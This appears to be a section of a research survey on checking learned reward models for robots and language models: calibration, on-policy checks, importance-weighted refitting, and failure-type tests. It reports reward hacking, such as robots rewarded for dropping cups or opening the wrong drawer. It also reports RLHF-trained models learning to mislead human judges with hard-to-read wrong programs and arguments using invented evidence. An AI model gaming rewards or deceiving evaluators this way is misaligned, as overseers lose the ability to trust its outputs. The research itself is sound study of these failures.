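*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a learned reward that ranks whole runs well may still not train a good policy. The method adds the change in predicted progress to the reward at each step. If a robot drops a cup it is carrying to a shelf, a model that has learned progress from elapsed time may predict 0.6 just before the drop and 0.7 just after. With no discounting, the robot then earns a bonus of 0.1 for dropping the cup. If the model recognised that most of the progress had been lost and predicted 0.2 after the drop, the robot would lose 0.4.

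Comparisons between whole runs don't reliably correct this error. Labelling the run as worse than a successful one doesn't show when it went wrong. A failed run can contain useful steps, and a successful run can include a drop and a recovery. Nie and colleagues therefore labelled the moments when robots stalled, lost progress or recovered, and trained their reward to preserve the order of those moments. In the cup example, predicted progress must be lower after the drop than before it, but labellers don't have to specify how much lower.

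They started from the same reward model and trained it either on these labels or on preferences between whole runs, adding progress labels from successful runs in both cases. The labels for moments within runs improved policy learning more on simulated tasks. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, their reward led to an average success rate of 60.0% on three precise insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three tasks that involved moving objects, the averages were 90.0% and 81.7%. The real-robot results are less informative about the labels because the two rewards also used different base models and training data.

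These experiments mostly measure learning speed. Adding the change in predicted progress to a true reward for completing the task is a form of potential-based shaping, which in principle leaves the best policy unchanged even if the predictions are wrong. A bonus for dropping a cup can waste much of a 30-minute training session, but with enough training the robot could still learn to hold the cup. If the learned reward is the only reward, the same mistake can change which behaviour earns the most reward.

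The three groups agree that training a robot reward requires examples of bad behaviour. They differ on whether real failures, artificial ones or labelled moments within a run are the most useful, and nobody has compared all three under the same conditions.

### Why do the correlations differ so much?

| Rewards compared | How the policies used them | Correlation between test score and result |
|---|---|---|
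| 113 language reward models | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Robot reward at several stages of its training | Reinforcement learning | 0.83 |
| 10 language reward models with flipped labels | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| The same 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| 13 language reward models | Policy gradient training | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| 6 language reward models, personal preferences | Best-of-16 | 0.26 |
| The same 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

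How well test scores predict policy quality depends partly on how widely the rewards differ in quality. As with trajectories, a narrower range lowers the correlation. By the formula given earlier for narrow ranges, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.51 if the reward models' scores had a third of the spread, and to about 0.40 with a quarter. The robot rewards varied very widely in quality, so a strong correlation was easy to get. Test scores would probably help much less in choosing among several good reward models, because their quality varies less.

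Range can't explain everything, because the benchmark scores of the 13 reward models in Shang and colleagues' study varied widely. How the policies used the rewards probably matters more there. Best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.8 nats and depends only on how the reward model ranks the starting policy's responses, which is close to what accuracy measures. Policy gradient training also depends on the gaps between scores, and it can lead the policy to write responses that the starting model almost never would. Lineage may also have contributed, because the four policies came from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families and no reward model could share a lineage with all of them.

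The length of training also affects which test is best. In a short run, a reward with high variance works better, even if it makes some mistakes, because the policy has no time to exploit them. In a long run, the slow start caused by low variance matters less, and mistakes in scoring very good responses matter more. If different rewards work best for short and long runs, a single test score can't predict both results well.

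Finally, the source of the test responses matters. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the policy's own responses, whereas Razin and colleagues found that reward models were poor choices for training if they were accurate on other models' responses but inaccurate on the policy's own. The results probably differ because the two groups made their reward models differently. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which makes a reward model worse on everyone's responses, so almost any test set will detect it. Razin and colleagues fitted reward models to responses from different sources, which makes each one better on its own source. Of the five learned reward models in their experiment, the one that was most accurate on the policy's responses was the least accurate on other models' responses.

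Both groups took the "policy's own" test responses from the model before training. PPO without a KL penalty can make the policy's responses very different from these, and a reward model's accuracy on the test responses may then be a poor guide to how it scores the new ones.

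## How can the reward be checked on the behaviour that training produces?

Held-out tests mostly use behaviour recorded before training, and a learning curve reduces each checkpoint to an average. An on-policy check compares the two rewards response by response, on samples from the policy as it stands at each stage of training. It has five steps:

1. At regular intervals, say every ten training steps, save a copy of the policy.
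2. Draw a few hundred new responses from it, using the same prompts every time.
3. Score each response with the learned reward and with the true reward, which plays no part in training.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two scores, the calibration error and the mean gap.
5. Plot all three against the number of training steps and, for a language model, against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

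A policy's responses often become more alike as it improves. This alone lowers the correlation between the learned and true rewards, so the plot should also show the typical error.

Calibration applies to rewards that are probabilities. If a reward gives many responses a score of 0.8, about 80% of them should be correct. To measure the calibration error, researchers sort the responses into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average these differences, weighted by bin size. Suppose one bin has 60 responses with an average score of 0.9, and 51 (85%) are correct, while another has 40 responses with an average score of 0.3, and 16 (40%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

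The mean gap is the average score minus the share correct. Here it is only 0.66 − 0.67 = −0.01, because the reward is too high in one bin and too low in the other, and the errors nearly cancel. A constant reward of 0.67 would have no mean gap and no calibration error, but a policy would learn nothing from it, so neither number can replace the correlation.

The Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two reward scores into the probability that one response is preferred to the other, so researchers can check calibration even though most learned rewards aren't probabilities. For example, they can check whether responses with a predicted 73% chance of being preferred are preferred in about 73% of such pairs. To measure the mean gap between the learned and true rewards, they can put both on one scale before training and keep that scale fixed.

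### A check on 25,600 answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran this kind of check on mathematics problems with almost no extra computation. Their 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems at every training step. A program compared all 256 answers with the answer key and logged the results, which had zero weight in training. Each 100-step run produced 25,600 labelled answers.

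The learned reward came from a judge, a language model with about 26 billion parameters that reads a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted its probabilities with two numbers fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then froze the judge. As a baseline, they used the judge's underlying language model without the special training and took the probabilities it gave to the options "correct" and "incorrect".

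| On the policy's own answers | Learned reward | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Mean squared error | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Gap between reward and truth over 100 steps | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

The calibration error is at least as large as the size of the mean gap, so a steady underestimate of about 0.05 accounts for most of the 0.074 error. A constant underestimate is fairly harmless here because the training algorithm, GRPO, uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same problem.

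The policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% after training on the answer key and 72.8% after training on a random reward. The average answer also grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens. The extra length was probably useful, rather than a way to exploit a judge that scores long answers higher, because answers grew to 1,049 tokens under the answer key too.

Training on the better-calibrated reward didn't clearly produce a better policy. The baseline's policy reached 75.5%, and the 1.3-point difference is within the noise. One reason is that in 57% of the groups of eight, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the policy could learn little from those groups with either reward.

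Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100 steps on a small model are good evidence that this policy, in this run, did not start producing many answers that the reward badly overrated, but they are weak evidence about step 1,000. The experiment used a single seed. Its judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, which may make the judge's errors harder to find, and a larger policy might find them sooner.

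The mean gap can also miss a new fault while it is rare. If 1% of answers were wrong but scored 1, the gap would change by only 0.01, which is within the reported band. With 256 answers per step, chance moves a single step's gap by about 0.017, so researchers need to average several steps to detect even a somewhat larger change.

The result depends heavily on the prompts. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. The judge gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct, so the gap changed sign, to +0.11. The judge still ranked answers fairly well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one 89% of the time. The two fitted numbers came from answers of mixed difficulty and didn't work for these harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting them on about a hundred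 labelled hard answers. In a separate test on programming problems, 100 new labels reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

On-policy samples are much less useful without a true score. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to 128 test prompts every five steps but scored them only with learned rewards. Their method keeps updating the reward during training, using the policy's internal activations and treating the highest-scoring response in each group as the preferred one. They took the updated reward's higher scores, compared with those of a frozen reward, as a sign of good calibration, but a reward that had drifted towards the policy's mistakes would give higher scores too. Their better evidence is that the reward's accuracy on a separate set of labelled comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and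 to 78.6% with another.

### Reusing old labels for a new policy

When an on-policy check finds that the reward has become less accurate, the obvious remedy is to label the new policy's responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to avoid the cost by refitting the reward to the old comparisons, with more weight on those that the new policy would be likely to produce. For a comparison between responses y₁ and y₂, the importance weight is

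[π(y₁) / π₀(y₁)] × [π(y₂) / π₀(y₂)],

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy that wrote the responses. Each bracket is a density ratio.

Suppose the starting policy wrote short responses 80% of the time and long ones 20% of the time, and training reversed these figures. The ratio is then 0.25 for a short response and 4 for a long one.

| Comparison | Share of the old data | Weight | Share after weighting |
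|---|---|---|---|
| Two short responses | 64% | 0.0625 | 4% |
| One short, one long | 32% | 1 | 32% |
| Two long responses | 4% | 16 | 64% |

The weighted data have exactly the mix that the new policy would produce. But only 40 of the 1,000 old comparisons are between two long responses, and these now carry 64% of the weight, so a few wrong labels among them may make the refitted reward wrong as well. A standard measure of this variance problem is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 95, so the 1,000 weighted comparisons are roughly as informative as 95 unweighted ones.

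Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the refitted reward's extra loss, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Part of the bound shrinks only with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so keeping that part the same size when the largest weight is 16 rather than 1 takes 256 times as much data.

Applying the same weights to an old labelled test set could give an estimate of the reward's accuracy on the current policy, but with the same variance problem. A small effective sample size would be a sign that new labels are needed.

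They demonstrated the full effect in a toy task, where an action is a point on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. The network was accurate near the starting policy's actions, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then dropped. Refitting with importance weights after every 200,000 samples restored the accuracy, and the policy was close to the best possible after three rounds. Weighting helps here because such a small network can't fit the reward accurately everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. Weighting can't supply information about regions with no data.

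The evidence from language models is less direct because it consists of win rates, not measurements of the reward's accuracy as the policy changed. When a gold model judged summaries of Reddit posts, the share that beat the reference summary rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after three rounds.

Importance weights may explain only a small part of that gain. If a policy makes each of a response's 50 tokens 10% more likely, the whole response becomes 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as likely. The weight for a pair of such responses is the product of their two ratios, about 13,800. To keep the variance down, Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001, which turns 13,800 into 1.01. Most comparisons therefore count almost equally when the reward is refitted.

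They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the starting one. In a test with a single seed, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with the new penalty alone and 71.7% with the full method, so about two-thirds of the improvement came without refitting the reward.

### Testing frozen robot rewards by type of failure

An on-policy check can give good results while one kind of failure becomes more common, as wrong-drawer failures did in training on Robometer. Luo and colleagues detected this because their test set-up, CriticHack, keeps the visual reward frozen and labels every run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. The labels come from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which is not given to the reward.

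One explanation for the result comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the frequency of each run by exp(reward / β). When the penalty is strong enough that the policy moves only a little, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average of the runs it competes with. Wrong-drawer runs can therefore become more common without scoring higher than successes.

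The drawer task gives a rough numerical check. Before training, 17.2% of runs succeeded, with an average Robometer score of 0.64. Another 14.1% opened the wrong drawer and averaged 0.61. The average over all runs was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If β is 0.5, a value chosen here for illustration, and every run gets its group's average score, the formula predicts 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures after training. The actual shares were 27% and 25%, so both groups grew while the share of runs that achieved little fell.

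This suggests that researchers can check a candidate reward before training by running the starting policy, labelling the outcomes, scoring them with the reward and comparing the average scores. On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer run can replace any other run, so researchers would compare wrong-drawer runs with all runs. On the stacking task, the starting policy picks a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one, and researchers would compare wrong-cube runs with successful runs.

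| Task and reward | Average score, wrong object | Average score it must exceed | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with re-rendered images | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, Robometer with re-rendered images | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

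The re-rendered versions are meant to correct the reward. After each run, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, renders the images again and passes them to Robometer, so the robot gets no credit for opening the wrong drawer. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded about as often as those from ordinary Robometer training, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials rather than 24.2%.

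The check's predictions were right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. The check needs 120 to 512 labelled runs, while training once uses 5,040. In a simplified version of the drawer task, where training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy, the difference in average scores correlated at 0.80 with the change in wrong-drawer failures. The reward's ability to rank successes above wrong-drawer runs correlated at only 0.10 with that change.

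The nine studies cover only two tasks, and most use some version of Robometer. The prediction is also only approximate when training changes the policy's whole network, because training can produce behaviour that the starting policy never showed. When the penalty is weak, the averages matter less than which runs score highest. In the simplified drawer task, one training algorithm changed the policy so much that wrong-drawer runs replaced successes.

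Researchers also need to know which failures to label. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, offer a starting list for robots: movement that has no effect, a wrong destination or other violated condition, a result that is achieved and then lost, and a camera view that doesn't show the outcome. They tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Scores for whole runs were often good enough to pick out the better runs, but scores during a run followed its progression more closely than the actual state of the task. None of the models signalled that the view needed to judge the outcome was missing. Ordinary test sets contain few examples of the first three problems, so researchers may have to look for them deliberately.

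### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a researcher labels n independent responses from the current policy and finds no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). That chance is 5% when pn is about 3, so the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 3/n.

The limit applies only to the policy that produced the sample. If the learned reward overrates the faulty responses, further optimisation will make them more common. The table shows how common they could become under best-of-n sampling from the same policy, if a faulty response were chosen whenever the n samples included one.

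| Clean responses | Highest plausible fault rate | After best-of-10 | After best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

Responses to the same prompt are often not independent. If a fault depended entirely on the prompt, 256 clean responses to 32 prompts would count as only 32 observations, and the fault could still affect about 9% of prompts.

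Refitting the reward can also make a clean sample abruptly out of date. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how the best policy depends on the reward, identifies near ties as the main source of instability. If one response scores 0.80 and another 0.79, a refit that adds 0.02 to the second switches the best policy from always giving the first to always giving the second. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy makes such changes gradual, though the policy then earns somewhat less reward. Without that bonus, even a tiny change to the reward is a reason to sample again.

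### When nobody can compute the truth

For most real tasks, the closest substitute for a true score is fresh human judgment. People compare pairs of responses from the current policy, and researchers keep the resulting labels out of the reward's training data. If the reward's rankings match 75% of 300 such labels, the margin of error is about five percentage points.

But training a model can also make people worse at judging its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a hidden set. The researchers trained the question-answering model on either a general reward fitted to preferences from a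 public chatbot comparison site or a reward fitted to people's judgments of this task. The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

They then asked 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges did not know whether a response came from before or after training.

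| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong responses that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

For the general reward, Xu reports that the oracle measure, the share of answers that were actually correct, fell by 1.8 points. With 250 questions, a change that small could easily be chance, so it is better evidence of no improvement than of a decline.

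The last column is enough to explain a rise in approval of about this size. Suppose half the answers are correct throughout and people keep accepting 70% of those. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 47% to 70%, overall approval rises by nearly 12 points without any more correct answers.

The programming judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the judges' own tests. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes used invented evidence. When the researchers trained a model on the true answers instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often, so the flawed reward was probably responsible.

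An on-policy check that uses people as the reference can therefore fail if the policy learns to write errors that fool both the reward and the judges, because the two will keep agreeing. One safeguard is to mix in questions with known answers at every checkpoint and track how often people accept a wrong answer. A rising rate means the reference is getting worse. More time or more expert judges may help, though Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't test either. People remain a good reference for errors they can see, such as the spilled food in Tian and colleagues' robot study.

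Another option is to score the samples with several separately trained rewards and have people label the responses on which the rewards disagree. Agreement is less informative, because the rewards can share the same flaw. Robometer and RoboReward-8B come from different research groups, yet both gave wrong-drawer runs almost the same average score as successes, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

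Researchers can also inspect the reward itself. A saliency map shows how strongly each part of the input affects the reward, but not what rule the reward follows, so Michaud and colleagues also needed altered images to test their guess about the grid reward.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) describes a method that takes part of a run by a policy trained on the learned reward, generates an alternative from the same starting state, and shows the average reward of each. The method searches for alternatives that are short, realistic and similar to the original but earn a clearly different reward. For example, if a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, a user may infer that the reward penalises swerving and then judge whether it should.

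The method was tested on one reward in a grid world where an agent rescues people from a burning building. A neural network stood in for the human user. After learning from 800 pairs, it predicted the rewards of new trajectories with a correlation of at most 0.60, which means it accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. It learned much more from carefully chosen pairs than from random ones. It is unknown whether people would learn as much.

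### What to report with a check

Readers need six facts to interpret any of these checks:

- Source of the trajectories: which policy and checkpoint produced them, from which prompts or starting states, and how the researchers selected them.
- Range of quality: the spread of true scores and the number of failures of each type.
- Seeds: how many rewards the researchers fitted and how many policies they trained on each, with a separate result for every run.
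- Training length: the number of steps and samples, and whether the reward was frozen.
- Distance moved: the KL divergence from the starting policy or, for a robot, how far the states it visits differ from those in the reward's data.
- Relearning: whether a new policy, trained from scratch on the final frozen reward, also did well.
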